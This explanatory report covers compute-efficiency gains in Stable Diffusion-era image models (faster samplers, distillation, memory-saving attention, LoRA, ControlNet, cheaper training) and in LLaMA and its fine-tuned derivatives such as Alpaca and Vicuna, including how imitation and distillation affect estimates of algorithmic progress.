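The sampler follows a curved path from noise to image, and the network supplies the direction at each point. DDIM, an early fast sampler, treats the network's prediction as constant during each step. If the steps are long, DDIM strays from the curve and ends at the wrong point.

In *DPM-Solver++*, Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2022) account for how the model's prediction changes from step to step. The version they recommend for guided images keeps the prediction from the previous step. When the steps are equal in size, it uses 1.5 times the latest prediction minus 0.5 times the previous one. This extrapolation requires no extra pass through the model and no retraining.

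The same group, at Tsinghua and Renmin universities, had already used extrapolation in *DPM-Solver* (2022), which produced images in 15 passes comparable to those DDIM produced in 100. But strong guidance amplifies changes in the network's prediction, so the extrapolation overshot. DPM-Solver++ avoids this by extrapolating the network's estimate of the clean image instead of its estimate of the noise. For pixel-based models, it also clips estimates that fall outside the range of real images.

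Lu and colleagues report good guided images in 15 to 20 steps, compared with 100 to 250 for DDIM. The saving was smaller for Stable Diffusion because its usual sampler was already better than DDIM, needing only about 50 steps. Going from 50 steps to 20 cuts compute by a factor of 2.5.

Images generated in 20 steps lose little quality. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), a common measure of quality, compares a set of generated images with a set of real ones, and lower scores are better. In one test on small images that Mao and colleagues reproduce, DPM-Solver++ scored 4.82 with 10 passes, 4.81 with 20 and 4.98 with 30, so additional passes didn't help.

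Below about ten steps, better extrapolation isn't enough to maintain image quality. In *Adversarial Diffusion Distillation*, Sauer, Lorenz and colleagues (2023) tested Stable Diffusion 1.5 with the original DPM-Solver and found that FID worsened from 20.1 with 25 steps to 31.7 with eight.

### Training a model to take larger steps

Reducing the number of steps further requires retraining. In distillation, a student model learns to match the output of the original model, its teacher, in far fewer steps. Salimans and Ho published a gradual version in early 2022. Each round trains a student to match two of the teacher's steps with one, and that student becomes the teacher for the next round. Meng and co-authors trained the student to reproduce the guided prediction directly, which also removes the second pass that guidance requires.

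Consistency models, which Song and co-authors at OpenAI introduced in 2023, avoid the repeated rounds. All the points on one path from noise lead to the same final image, so a network that predicts the end of the path should give the same answer at any two of them. *DBLP* (2025), a later paper that uses the method, writes this as:

f(xₜ, t) = f(xₜ′, t′)

In training, the teacher takes a step along the path and the student makes a prediction from each end of that step. The loss penalises any difference between the two predictions. A separate rule requires the prediction at the clean end of the path to be the image itself, so the student can't succeed by always giving the same answer.

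*Latent Consistency Models* (2023), from Tsinghua, applied consistency distillation to Stable Diffusion and made 768 × 768 pixel images in one to four steps. The distillation took about 32 A100-hours, or 0.02% of the original training time. With four steps, the sampler predicts the finished image four times, adding some noise back between predictions.

The results are often blurry, especially after a single step, because the student still learns by matching its teacher's predictions and tends to average them. Sauer and colleagues at Stability AI added a second network, called a discriminator, which learns to distinguish the student's images from real photographs. The student is rewarded when the discriminator classifies its images as real, which discourages blur because blurry images are easy to detect. Training also compares the student's output with the teacher's prediction.

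In tests, the discriminator improved image quality far more than the comparison to the teacher did. Training with only the discriminator gave an FID of 20.8 (lower is better), training with only the comparison gave 315.6, and using both gave 20.6. The student also needed to start from the parameters of a trained diffusion model, since one that started from random parameters scored 293.6.

A distilled one-step version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 scored 19.7, slightly better than the original with 25 steps, and took 0.09 seconds per image instead of 0.88. With guidance, the original's 25 steps require 50 passes through the network, so the number of passes fell fifty-fold but the time only about tenfold. Another distilled model took 0.09, 0.13 and 0.21 seconds for one, two and four steps. That suggests each step takes about 0.04 seconds and everything else, such as encoding the prompt and decoding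 the image, takes about 0.05. This fixed time is more than half the total for a one-step model, which helps explain why the time fell less than the number of passes.

Mao and colleagues reproduce a comparison for SDXL, a larger model that Stability AI released in 2023. Patch FID compares crops from the images, so it reflects fine detail better. A higher CLIP score means that an image matches its prompt more closely.

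| Version of SDXL | Passes | FID | Patch FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 | 19.4 | 21.4 | 0.332 |
| Latent consistency | 1 | 81.6 | 154.4 | 0.275 |
| Latent consistency | 4 | 22.2 | 33.9 | 0.317 |
| SDXL-Turbo (adversarial distillation) | 1 | 24.6 | 23.9 | 0.337 |
| DMD2 | 1 | 19.0 | 27.0 | 0.336 |
| DMD2 | 4 | 19.3 | 20.9 | 0.332 |

DMD2, a 2024 method from MIT and Adobe, trains the student to match the overall distribution of the teacher's images instead of copying them one by one. With four passes, a 25th as many as the original needs, the student equals the original on all three measures. With one pass, it loses some fine detail. *Fast High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Adversarial Diffusion Distillation* (2024) likewise claims that SD3-Turbo matches the image quality of its teacher, Stable Diffusion 3, in four steps.

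These scores don't capture some of the losses. Sauer and colleagues found that their student model's images were slightly less varied than its teacher's, and *NitroFusion* (2024) lists reduced diversity and unstable training as general problems of adversarial methods. *SDXL-Lightning* (2024) reports that SDXL-Turbo works only up to 512 pixels and is less compatible with the add-ons that users had made for the original model, so it may be worse for people who rely on them.

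### Saving memory

Running a model at home depends on memory as much as on compute. Stable Diffusion needed 6.9 GB of graphics card memory, according to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release*, and many home computers had less.

The simplest way to save memory is half precision, which stores each number in 16 bits instead of 32. This reduces the memory needed for the 983 million parameters of the U-Net and text encoder from about 4 GB to 2 GB. CompVis recommends half precision for graphics cards with less than 10 GB of memory. The number of operations stays the same, but many processors perform them faster at half precision.

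Attention, which here relates positions in the image instead of tokens, also uses a lot of memory. The latent grid has 64 × 64 = 4,096 positions, so comparing every position with every other gives about 16.8 million numbers. The largest attention layers do this eight times in parallel, and guidance doubles the total. At 32 bits per number, one of these layers needs about 1.1 GB to store the comparisons.

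A program can compute the comparisons for 512 positions, use them, discard them, and move on to the next 512, which reduces the memory they take up from 1.1 GB to about 0.13 GB. The arithmetic is essentially the same. Rabe and Staats at Google had described memory-efficient attention in 2021, and within weeks of Stable Diffusion's release, users were sharing modified versions that computed attention in pieces. Some of these ran on cards with 4 GB of memory, but more slowly.

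FlashAttention, which Tri Dao and co-authors at Stanford published in May 2022, also saves time. It splits the attention calculation into blocks small enough to fit in the processor's fastest memory and keeps running totals, so it never writes the full table of comparisons to the slower main memory. Moving data often takes longer than the arithmetic, so FlashAttention finishes sooner even though it performs about as many operations as standard attention.

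None of this changes the compute per image much, so it shouldn't be counted with the reduction from 100 passes to four. But it did determine how many people could experiment with the model.

### Teaching the model new things

Stable Diffusion couldn't draw a particular person's dog, and users could specify a pose only by describing it in words. Four methods added abilities like these with far less training than the original model needed.

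Textual inversion, from Gal and co-authors at Tel Aviv University and NVIDIA, leaves the whole network unchanged. The text encoder represents each word as a list of numbers, and textual inversion finds a new list (768 numbers in Stable Diffusion 1) that makes the model draw the object in the user's photographs. The user can then put the new "word" in any prompt. Because the network doesn't change, the method can only produce things the model could already draw, and it often gets the details of a face wrong.

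DreamBooth, from Ruiz and co-authors at Google and Boston University, instead fine-tunes the network. It ties the subject to a rare word, as in "a [rare word] dog". Training on five photographs of one dog could make the model draw that dog whenever a prompt mentions any dog. To prevent this, DreamBooth also trains on images of ordinary dogs that the model generated beforehand. DreamBooth captures a subject better than textual inversion does, but each subject requires its own copy of the model, which takes up several gigabytes.

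LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, makes those copies small. Hu and co-authors at Microsoft devised it in 2021 for language models. Suppose a layer multiplies its input by a matrix W with d rows and k columns. LoRA leaves W fixed and trains an addition to it that is the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + BA, where B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns

The rank r is small, often 4 to 128. In a layer of Stable Diffusion with d = k = 1,280, W has 1,638,400 parameters. With r = 4, B and A together have 4 × (1,280 + 1,280) = 10,240, or 1/160 as many. The rank-4 matrices for all the attention layers of the U-Net have 797,184 parameters in total, less than 0.1% of the number in the network. At 32 bits each, they take up about 3 MB.

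LoRA saves much more memory than compute. Training the whole U-Net with the standard method takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, to store the parameter, its gradient and two running averages. That comes to nearly 14 GB before the program processes any images. With LoRA, the program stores gradients and running averages only for the small matrices. But it still has to run the whole network forwards and pass the error back through it, so LoRA saves at most about a third of the operations. After training, the user can add BA to W, and the model runs at its original speed.

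ControlNet, from Zhang, Rao and Agrawala at Stanford in February 2023, lets the user guide an image's layout with a second image, such as a line drawing, a depth map or a posed stick figure. It freezes the original model, copies the half of the U-Net that processes the input, and trains the copy to use the second image. The copy feeds into the original through connections whose weights start at zero, so the combined model initially behaves exactly like the original, and training can't damage its existing abilities.

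| Method | What it trains | Example images | Hardware used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textual inversion | 768 numbers for one new word | 3 to 5 | Two V100 data-centre processors, about 2 hours |
| DreamBooth | The U-Net, 860 million parameters | 3 to 5 | One A100, about 5 minutes |
| LoRA, rank 4 | 0.8 million parameters | From a handful to hundreds | One graphics card with 11 GB, about 5 hours in an early example with 833 images |
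| ControlNet | A partial copy, about 360 million parameters | 50,000 to 3 million | From one home graphics card for 5 days to 600 A100-hours |

(The textual inversion experiments used an earlier latent diffusion model, whose word lists were longer.)

ControlNet also increases the compute needed to generate each image, because the copy runs alongside the original at every step. The others add no compute, or almost none, at run time.

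Most of these abilities have no compute-equivalent gain. For example, no amount of extra training on public images would teach a model what a particular person's dog looks like. ControlNet allows a rough comparison because Stability AI had trained its own version of Stable Diffusion 2 to follow depth maps, using more than 12 million images and thousands of A100-hours. Zhang's team trained a ControlNet for the same task on 200,000 images, using one consumer graphics card for five days. Twelve people studied examples from both models and then tried to tell their images apart. They were right 52% of the time, about the same as guessing.

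### Inventors and adapters

Latent Space argues that researchers are good at making new base models, and that the open-source community is better at finding uses for them and making them practical. Its best example is DreamBooth. Google's team had mainly used Imagen, which Google kept private, so outsiders could read about the method but not try it. A version for Stable Diffusion appeared 12 days later. Over the next 25 days, developers cut its memory use by 79%, and on 8 October 2022 it ran in 8 GB of memory.

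People outside the project did most of this, but they had relevant expertise. Xavier Xiao had a PhD in generative models and optimisation and worked at Amazon's cloud division, and Shivam Shrirao was a senior computer-vision engineer. Matteo Serva helped them. They used existing techniques, such as storing the two running averages in 8 bits instead of 32, which saves about 5 GB for a network of this size. Recomputing intermediate results instead of storing them saves more memory but increases compute.

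Microsoft published LoRA for language models, and in December 2022 the developer Simo Ryu released a version for Stable Diffusion. Because LoRA files are small, users could easily swap styles and characters or combine several in one image. In late 2023, the Tsinghua team and staff at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, packaged latent consistency as a LoRA. This let people speed up many of the community's modified models without distilling each one.

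Hobbyists did the most to spread and combine the methods. A pseudonymous developer, AUTOMATIC1111, built the most popular interface for Stable Diffusion. Its menu included the new samplers, many of them through a library by Katherine Crowson, a developer at Stability AI. Users wrote guides, shared prompts and added the model to programs such as Photoshop.

They also popularised the negative prompt, a description of what the image should not contain. The sampler uses it in place of the empty prompt in the guidance formula, which moves the prediction away from descriptions such as "blurry, extra fingers". This requires no additional compute, because guidance already runs the model a second time at each step.

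People who popularize a technique can be mistaken for its inventors. Latent Space credits users with spreading inpainting but doesn't identify who invented it. Rombach and colleagues had already trained inpainting models in 2021 and compared them with several older ones. Universities and companies also produced nearly all the large reductions in compute per image.

Latent consistency models, adversarial distillation and ControlNet all started from Stable Diffusion's parameters. Of the three teams, only Stability AI's own would have had those parameters without the open release. We can't tell how much of this work companies would have done privately on closed models.

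### Training a comparable model from scratch

New image models also took less compute to train. PixArt-α, which Junsong Chen and co-authors at Huawei and several universities published in 2023, was trained on 25 million images, while Stable Diffusion's training set had around two billion. Many captions on the web describe their images badly, so the team used another model to write detailed ones. They also started with a network already trained to generate images of the 1,000 categories in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs.

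In 2024 Sehwag and co-authors, mostly at Sony AI, reduced the cost further by hiding up to 75% of each image during most of the training, so the main network had as few as a quarter of the patches to process. Hiding patches usually harms the result. To limit this, a small network first mixes information between neighbouring patches, so the remaining patches carry some information about the hidden ones.

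Two later projects used other methods to train models on similar budgets. Degeorge and co-authors (2025) used only ImageNet's 1.2 million photographs, with new machine-written captions and altered copies of the images. In 2026 Photoroom, a photo-editing company, combined several recent training methods in a 24-hour run on 32 processors.

| Model | Processor time | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1 (2022) | 150,000 A100-hours | $320,000 to $600,000 |
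| PixArt-α (2023) | about 18,000 A100-hours | $28,400 |
| Sehwag and co-authors (2024) | about 500 H100-hours | $1,890 |
| Degeorge and co-authors (2025) | about 500 H100-hours | not stated |
| Photoroom (2026) | about 770 H200-hours | about $1,500 |

The H100 and H200 are newer than the A100, but even if one H100-hour is counted as three A100-hours, Sehwag's team used about a hundredth of the processor time that Stable Diffusion's makers used.

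That figure overstates the progress in training methods, because the newer projects borrowed more from other models. PixArt-α and Sehwag's model use ready-made autoencoders and text encoders, and their budgets exclude the cost of training them. Stable Diffusion also used a ready-made text encoder. About 15 million of the 37 million images in Sehwag's training data came from other image generators, including Stable Diffusion. Training on these images is partly distillation, and it would have been harder without the earlier, expensive models.

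The models also aren't equally good on every measure. On a standard set of captioned photographs, PixArt-α reported an FID of 7.3 (lower is better), compared with 9.6 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, but Sehwag's team reported 12.7 for its own model. Degeorge's team's model scored higher than the much larger SDXL on GenEval, which checks whether an image contains the requested objects in the right number, colour and position. But that model was trained only on ImageNet, so it can probably depict far fewer artists, places and styles, which GenEval doesn't test.

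### Why image quality has no agreed compute equivalent

Davidson's team could estimate compute-equivalent gains for language models because the models' benchmark scores rise fairly steadily with training compute. A similar estimate for image models would need a measure of image quality that also rises fairly steadily with training compute, and neither of the usual measures is reliable enough.

To calculate the FID, a program passes thousands of real and generated images through Inception, an older image-recognition network, and records the network's internal features. It then compares the mean μ and covariance Σ of the features in the two sets:

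FID = |μ₁ − μ₂|² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

The first term is large when the average features differ. The second depends on how the features vary, so a model that keeps generating nearly the same image gets a bad score. FID can reveal a loss of variety across a set of images, but it can't measure the quality of a single image or whether an image matches its prompt.

FID can also rank models differently from how people judge them. Sauer and colleagues got a better FID from a student based on Stable Diffusion 2.1 (20.6) than from one based on the larger SDXL (28.4), although they considered SDXL's images better and closer to their prompts. They suspect that SDXL's output is less varied. FID also depends on the model's settings and the number of images used. In the results that Mao and colleagues reproduce, raising SDXL's guidance from 6 to 8 worsened its FID from 19.4 to 20.4 but slightly improved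 its CLIP score. Sauer's team used 5,000 images and the SDXL guidance comparison used 10,000, so their FID scores shouldn't be ranked together.

For these reasons Sauer's team relied mainly on votes, asking people to choose the better of two images. People preferred the team's four-step model to SDXL with 50 steps in most comparisons. But the team had reduced all images to 512 pixels, and SDXL normally produces images at 1,024, so voters didn't see some of the detail in its images. Seeing one pair at a time also hides a lack of variety, so a model that drew the same beautiful face for every portrait request could win every vote.

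Votes also measure models only relative to each other. In the Elo system, a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of comparisons. Converting that lead into compute would require votes on a series of models trained the same way with different amounts of compute. Developers rarely publish such a series, and the result would still depend on the prompts and the voters.

A comparison is possible on a narrow task with fixed rules. Mao and colleagues list two families of models that generate images of ImageNet categories in a single pass. The largest model in the older family, MeanFlow, scores an FID of 3.43 (lower is better) using 119 billion operations per image. The smallest model in its successor, improved MeanFlow, scores 3.39 using 24.9 billion. The newer method therefore achieves about the same score with 4.8 times less run-time compute. This result applies only to 256 × 256 pixel images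 in 1,000 categories, a much easier task than drawing whatever a user describes.

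## LLaMA: a small model trained longer, then fine-tuned by others

Meta announced the language model LLaMA in February 2023. As with Stable Diffusion, outsiders soon had the parameters and within weeks were publishing modified versions. People often cite LLaMA as evidence of how much a community can add to an open model. To judge how much outsiders added, we need to know how good Meta's original model was.

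### Smaller models, more text

LLaMA is a family of four models with about 7 to 65 billion parameters. Touvron, Lavril and colleagues at Meta (*LLaMA*, 2023) wanted models that needed little compute to run, so they trained small models for longer than the Chinchilla rule of about 20 training tokens per parameter recommends. That rule doesn't account for the compute used to run a model after training. It would give a 10-billion-parameter model about 200 billion tokens, but the team found that its 7-billion-parameter model was still improving after a trillion.

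| Model | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training compute (FLOP) | A100-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 1.0 trillion | 149 | 4.0 × 10²² | 82,432 |
| LLaMA-13B | 1.0 trillion | 77 | 7.8 × 10²² | 135,168 |
| LLaMA-33B | 1.4 trillion | 43 | 2.7 × 10²³ | 530,432 |
| LLaMA-65B | 1.4 trillion | 21 | 5.5 × 10²³ | 1,022,362 |

Only the smaller models were trained on far more text than is compute-optimal. LLaMA-65B is almost exactly compute-optimal and close to Chinchilla in both size and amount of training text. For the compute Meta used to train LLaMA-13B, the rule gives about 25 billion parameters and 510 billion tokens. That model would probably have reached a slightly lower loss, but used about twice as much compute as LLaMA-13B for every token it generated.

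Other developers have since trained models on far more text per parameter. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, this ratio has roughly tripled every year since 2022 in open-weight models. Recent models use around 400 tokens per parameter, about 20 times the Chinchilla ratio.

### LLaMA-13B against GPT-3

By the usual formula, training LLaMA-13B took 6 × 13 billion × 1 trillion ≈ 7.8 × 10²² FLOP, about 4 times less than GPT-3's 3.15 × 10²³. Because LLaMA-13B is 13 times smaller, it also takes about 13 times less compute per token to run, and it fits on a single data-centre processor. These are its scores next to GPT-3's:

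| Benchmark | GPT-3 175B | LLaMA-13B |
|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) | 60.5 | 78.1 |
| ARC, easy set (school science) | 68.8 | 74.8 |
| ARC, challenge set | 51.4 | 52.7 |
| RACE, middle school (reading comprehension) | 58.4 | 61.6 |
| RACE, high school | 45.5 | 47.2 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 43.9 | 46.9 |
| WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to) | 70.2 | 73.0 |
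| Natural Questions (facts, with 64 examples) | 29.9 | 31.9 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a likely continuation) | 78.9 | 79.2 |
| PhysicalQA (everyday physical situations) | 81.0 | 80.1 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 57.6 | 56.4 |

LLaMA-13B scored higher than GPT-3 on nine of the eleven. The margins are about 3 points or less, except on BoolQ and the easy science questions. Touvron and colleagues took GPT-3's scores from earlier papers, so small differences in test conditions could affect the comparison. It is fair to say that LLaMA-13B matched GPT-3 and was usually slightly ahead.

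A factor of 4 in training compute still overstates the gain from Meta's methods, because GPT-3 was trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter. The 62-billion-parameter PaLM is a better comparison for LLaMA-33B. The two models took nearly the same training compute (2.9 and 2.7 × 10²³ FLOP, respectively), and PaLM's nearly 13 tokens per parameter put it much closer to the Chinchilla rule. LLaMA-33B scored higher on MMLU (57.8% against 53.7%), GSM8K (35.6% against 33.0%) and HumanEval (21.7% against 15.9%), but slightly lower on BoolQ and WinoGrande. LLaMA therefore keeps some advantage over an older model that isn't badly undertrained, and LLaMA-33B also uses about half as much compute per token.

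Touvron and colleagues didn't measure where that advantage came from. They filtered web text for quality and adopted several changes to the Transformer that other researchers had already proposed. LLaMA-65B scored 63.4% on MMLU, compared with 67.5% for Chinchilla. The team suspects this is because they used only 177 GB of books and academic papers, while Chinchilla's makers had up to 2 TB of books.

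All of these gains came from Meta's own training, before any outsider had worked on the model.

### The leak and the first derivatives

Meta granted access to LLaMA's parameters only "on a case-by-case basis" to researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry, according to Wikipedia's article *Llama (language model)*. Within a few days, anyone could download them. *Large language models are having their Stable Diffusion moment* (Willison, 2023) recounts that someone proposed an edit to LLaMA's public code page that added a BitTorrent link to the files. The licence still ruled out commercial use.

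The original LLaMA was awkward to use because Meta had trained it only to continue text. Given a question, it might write more questions instead of answering. Willison considered this lack of instruction tuning its biggest weakness, and most early derivatives tried to fix it.

The first well-known fine-tuned version of LLaMA was Alpaca, which Stanford released on 13 March 2023. Writing a good set of instructions and answers normally takes a lot of human work. Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) instead had OpenAI's text-davinci-003 write 52,000 of them, then fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on the result. They paid OpenAI less than $500 for the text and spent less than $100 on the fine-tuning, according to Futurism. In a blind comparison by the five student authors, Alpaca beat text-davinci-003 90 times and lost 89 times. Stanford later took down the public demo, partly because of the hosting costs.

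Eric J. Wang, a Stanford graduate, followed with Alpaca-LoRA, which The Stanford Daily's *How Stanford researchers attempted to make a new ChatGPT* (2023) describes as a spinoff. It used LoRA, a method that trains small added matrices. Stable Diffusion's users had adopted the method a few months earlier.

LMSYS, a group with members from Berkeley and other universities, released Vicuna on 30 March. The group had fine-tuned LLaMA-13B on about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had posted on the website ShareGPT. LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023) gives the training cost as about $300, which excludes the data because other people had already produced it. GPT-4 scored different models' answers to the same 80 questions, and Vicuna's total score was more than 90% of ChatGPT's.

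People widely repeated the "90%", usually without the footnote in which LMSYS called the evaluation "fun and non-scientific". A ratio of total marks is also easy to misread. If one model averages 8.7 out of 10 and another averages 8.0, the second has 92% of the first's marks, but that doesn't mean it can do 92% of what the first can.

### "We have no moat"

In May 2023 someone leaked an internal memo by a Google engineer titled "We have no moat, and neither does OpenAI", meaning that neither company had a lasting advantage over competitors. The engineer argued that outsiders had solved problems in weeks that Google still regarded as open, such as running a language model on a phone. LoRA had cut the cost of a round of fine-tuning to about $100, and small, carefully chosen datasets seemed to be enough. Because each improvement could build on the last, many people taking small steps could progress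 faster than a company that retrained a giant model every few months. The engineer concluded that Google should work with the open community instead of trying to outpace it, since customers would have little reason to pay for a restricted model if a free one was about as good.

The engineer conceded that Google's models still had a slight edge in quality, but some retellings dropped this. In June, Bruce Schneier and Jim Waldo summarised the memo in Schneier on Security's *Open-Source LLMs* as concluding that the community had an "overwhelming lead". They also thought open-source developers were not very good at original innovations but hard to beat once they picked one up, which fits what happened with Stable Diffusion.

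The argument about speed didn't depend on any benchmark, but the claim that free models were nearly as good relied heavily on the scores GPT-4 gave Vicuna. It therefore mattered whether those scores measured ability.

### What imitation copied

The most thorough test came from Berkeley later that month. For *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-2 and the two smaller LLaMA models to imitate ChatGPT, using up to 150 million tokens of its output, mostly from ShareGPT. About 70 crowd workers then compared the imitations with ChatGPT on 255 prompts, without knowing which model had written each answer. They rated about 70% of the best imitation's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

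On the MMLU, Natural Questions and HumanEval benchmarks, however, the models fine-tuned on this broad mixture did no better than plain LLaMA, and sometimes did worse. Starting from a larger model improved the results, but adding more imitation data didn't.

Gudibande and colleagues found the explanation in the style of the answers. They compared each model's answers with ChatGPT's, and used a second set of answers from ChatGPT to show how close a perfect imitation could get:

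| Similarity to ChatGPT | Plain LLaMA | After 150 million tokens | ChatGPT's second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 81% | 83% |
| Ends with a summary when ChatGPT does | 2% | 48% | 55% |
| Correlation in length | −0.11 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Authoritative tone | 57% | 98% | 98% |

The imitation had nearly reached the ceiling on style. In one example, it answered a question about machine learning with the same layout as ChatGPT and the same confidence, but its explanation was wrong throughout. A crowd worker who doesn't know the subject can easily miss this. GPT-4's ratings followed the same pattern as the crowd workers', which weakens the evidence for Vicuna. (The crowd workers also saw no programming questions, because the researchers didn't expect them to judge the answers reliably.)

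Narrow imitation worked much better. The team had ChatGPT write 6,000 short factual questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions, and fine-tuned LLaMA on those alone:

| Fine-tuning data | LLaMA-7B | LLaMA-13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| Questions like those in the test | 22 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31. With the targeted data, LLaMA-7B outscored the plain 13B model, which took about twice as much compute to train. By the survey's method, that is a compute-equivalent gain of at least 1.9 on this benchmark.

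Both effects may partly reflect the format of the answers. An answer counts only if it exactly matches the expected one, so a model trained to reply in paragraphs will lose marks even when its facts are right, and one trained to reply in a few words will gain marks. The fall from 17 to 10 therefore doesn't prove that LLaMA-7B lost any knowledge. Gudibande and colleagues suspect that the conversational style of the broad data conflicts with the benchmarks.

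Fine-tuning can still raise benchmark scores. Before this experiment, Meta's team had raised LLaMA-65B's MMLU score from 63.4% to 68.9% by fine-tuning it on instructions. The team followed a recipe from earlier Google work that used many academic tasks, which resemble benchmark questions far more than ChatGPT conversations do.

Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a model gets most of its knowledge from its original training and that light fine-tuning mainly helps it use that knowledge. Their 150 million tokens of fine-tuning data were less than a six-thousandth of what LLaMA-13B was originally trained on. They considered imitation useful where the starting model is strong, but thought that closing a large gap in underlying ability would take an enormous and much more varied dataset. This undercuts the memo's claim about quality but not its points about cost and speed, since people could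 make LLaMA respond in the style of a chatbot for a few hundred dollars.

### Where the figure of 46% comes from

People also cite a much larger figure for the community's contribution, an improvement of "up to 46%" on benchmarks. It comes from Meta's blog post *The Llama Ecosystem* (27 September 2023). By then, Meta had released Llama 2 under a licence that allowed most commercial use, and outsiders had published more than 7,000 derivatives on Hugging Face. Meta wrote that these had improved performance on common benchmarks by nearly 10% on average, and by up to 46% on datasets "like TruthQA".

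Meta compared Llama models with versions that other people had fine-tuned. It doesn't name the original model or the derivative that gained 46%, or describe how it ran the tests. It also doesn't say whether the gain is in percentage points or relative to the original score. If it is relative, a rise from 45% to 66% would be a gain of about 46%.

"TruthQA" is presumably TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out common misconceptions. Fine-tuning can improve a model's answers to such questions by making it more careful, without teaching it new facts. Scores also vary widely between models. Meta reported that the share of truthful answers rose from 33% for the first LLaMA with 7 billion parameters to 47% for the version with 13 billion, a relative gain of 42%. The 1.3-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 was slightly more truthful than the 175-billion one, so a compute-equivalent gain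 would be meaningless for that family.

The highest result among thousands of models also probably reflects some luck and tuning to the test. The average of nearly 10% is more informative, but it can't be converted into compute without a baseline either.

### Counting the teacher's compute

Alpaca and Vicuna are examples of distillation, and a student model's budget normally leaves out the compute that made its teacher. For Alpaca, the fine-tuning took three hours on eight A100s, or 0.03% of the processor time that Meta had used to train LLaMA-7B. Epoch AI has a speculative estimate for an earlier model in the same GPT-3.5 series as the teacher. That gives a rough account of three stages:

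| Stage | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning LLaMA-7B to make Alpaca | about 1 × 10¹⁹ |
| Training LLaMA-7B | 4.0 × 10²² |
| Training GPT-3.5 | about 2.6 × 10²⁴ |

The widely quoted $600 covers the first row and the price of 52,000 answers from the model in the third row. The second and third rows include only final training runs. Meta estimates that developing LLaMA took 2,638 megawatt-hours of electricity, about 3.4 times as much as training the four finished models.

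Counting all of GPT-3.5's training compute toward Alpaca would also be misleading, because OpenAI would have trained the model anyway and the same teacher can be used to train thousands of student models. Which rows to count depends on the question. The first row and the bill from OpenAI are enough to show how cheaply a small team can build a chatbot today, but measuring how much compute it takes to reach a level of ability from scratch requires counting the teacher's training too, or leaving out distilled models.

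Estimates of algorithmic progress can overstate efficiency gains when they leave out the compute used to train a distilled model's teacher. If Alpaca had matched text-davinci-003 on every benchmark, comparing LLaMA-7B's training compute with GPT-3.5's would suggest that training had become 65 times more efficient in about four months, even though Alpaca's makers had needed the larger model's output to achieve that result. A distilled model also rarely does much better than its teacher, so distillation mostly spreads existing abilities to other models rather than extending them.

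### Why it worked better in 2025

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 and six smaller models distilled from it. To make the smaller models, DeepSeek fine-tuned open models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families on about 800,000 examples produced with R1, most of them chains of thought. This time the benchmark scores rose a great deal. The distilled 32-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 72.6% of the problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, while R1 itself solved 79.8%. When DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to the same Qwen model, the model solved only 47%.

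Less than two weeks later, Niklas Muennighoff and co-authors showed in *s1* that far less data could be enough. They collected 59,000 questions and selected 1,000 that were difficult and varied, with chains of thought from one of Google's Gemini models. Fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on these took 26 minutes on 16 H100s and raised the number of AIME problems it solved from 8 to 15 out of 30. The number rose to 17 when a harness kept the model from stopping too early by adding the word "Wait" to its chain of thought. Training on all 59,000 examples gave 16. With only 30 problems, differences of one or two mean little, but the near-doubling after fine-tuning is stronger evidence of improvement.

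The starting models had changed most. Epoch AI estimates that Alibaba used 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, about 20 times as much as Meta used for LLaMA-13B. Scaling that up gives about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the 32-billion-parameter version, roughly the same as for DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek used to build R1. In 2023, by contrast, GPT-3.5 had taken about 33 times as much compute as LLaMA-13B. Gudibande and colleagues had expected imitation to fail when the gap between student and teacher was large, but the gap in compute was now small.

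The data also served a different purpose. A thousand examples can't contain many of the facts needed to answer Natural Questions, but they can show a model how to work through a problem and check the result. If the model has already learned the mathematics, that may be all it lacks. The near-equal scores with 1,000 and 59,000 examples support this explanation, since a model that was learning mathematics from the examples should have benefited more from the larger set. The training also targeted the kind of problem in the test, as it did with the 6,000 factual questions in 2023.

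The 2025 results are therefore compatible with the Berkeley findings, even though the headlines were opposite. The student models also used more compute at run time, because they learned to write chains of thought that were long as well as good. News reports put the cost of training s1 at under $50, which again excludes the cost of developing Qwen and Gemini.

### How far open models trail

Distillation is one reason to expect open-weight models to stay close behind closed ones. Epoch AI tracks the gap with its Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. From January 2023 to October 2025, the best open-weight model was on average three months behind the best model of any kind. Between January and May 2026, the average gap was four months, or 8 points on the index.

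The method is lenient towards open models. For each day, Epoch AI takes the best open-weight model and looks for the latest date on which the leading model was not significantly better. An open model counts as having caught up if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of random resamplings of the benchmark data. If its score had to be strictly higher, the average lag for 2026 would be six months. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.6 in April 2026, above GPT-5 from the previous August (150.0) but below Gemini 3 Pro from November (153.5).

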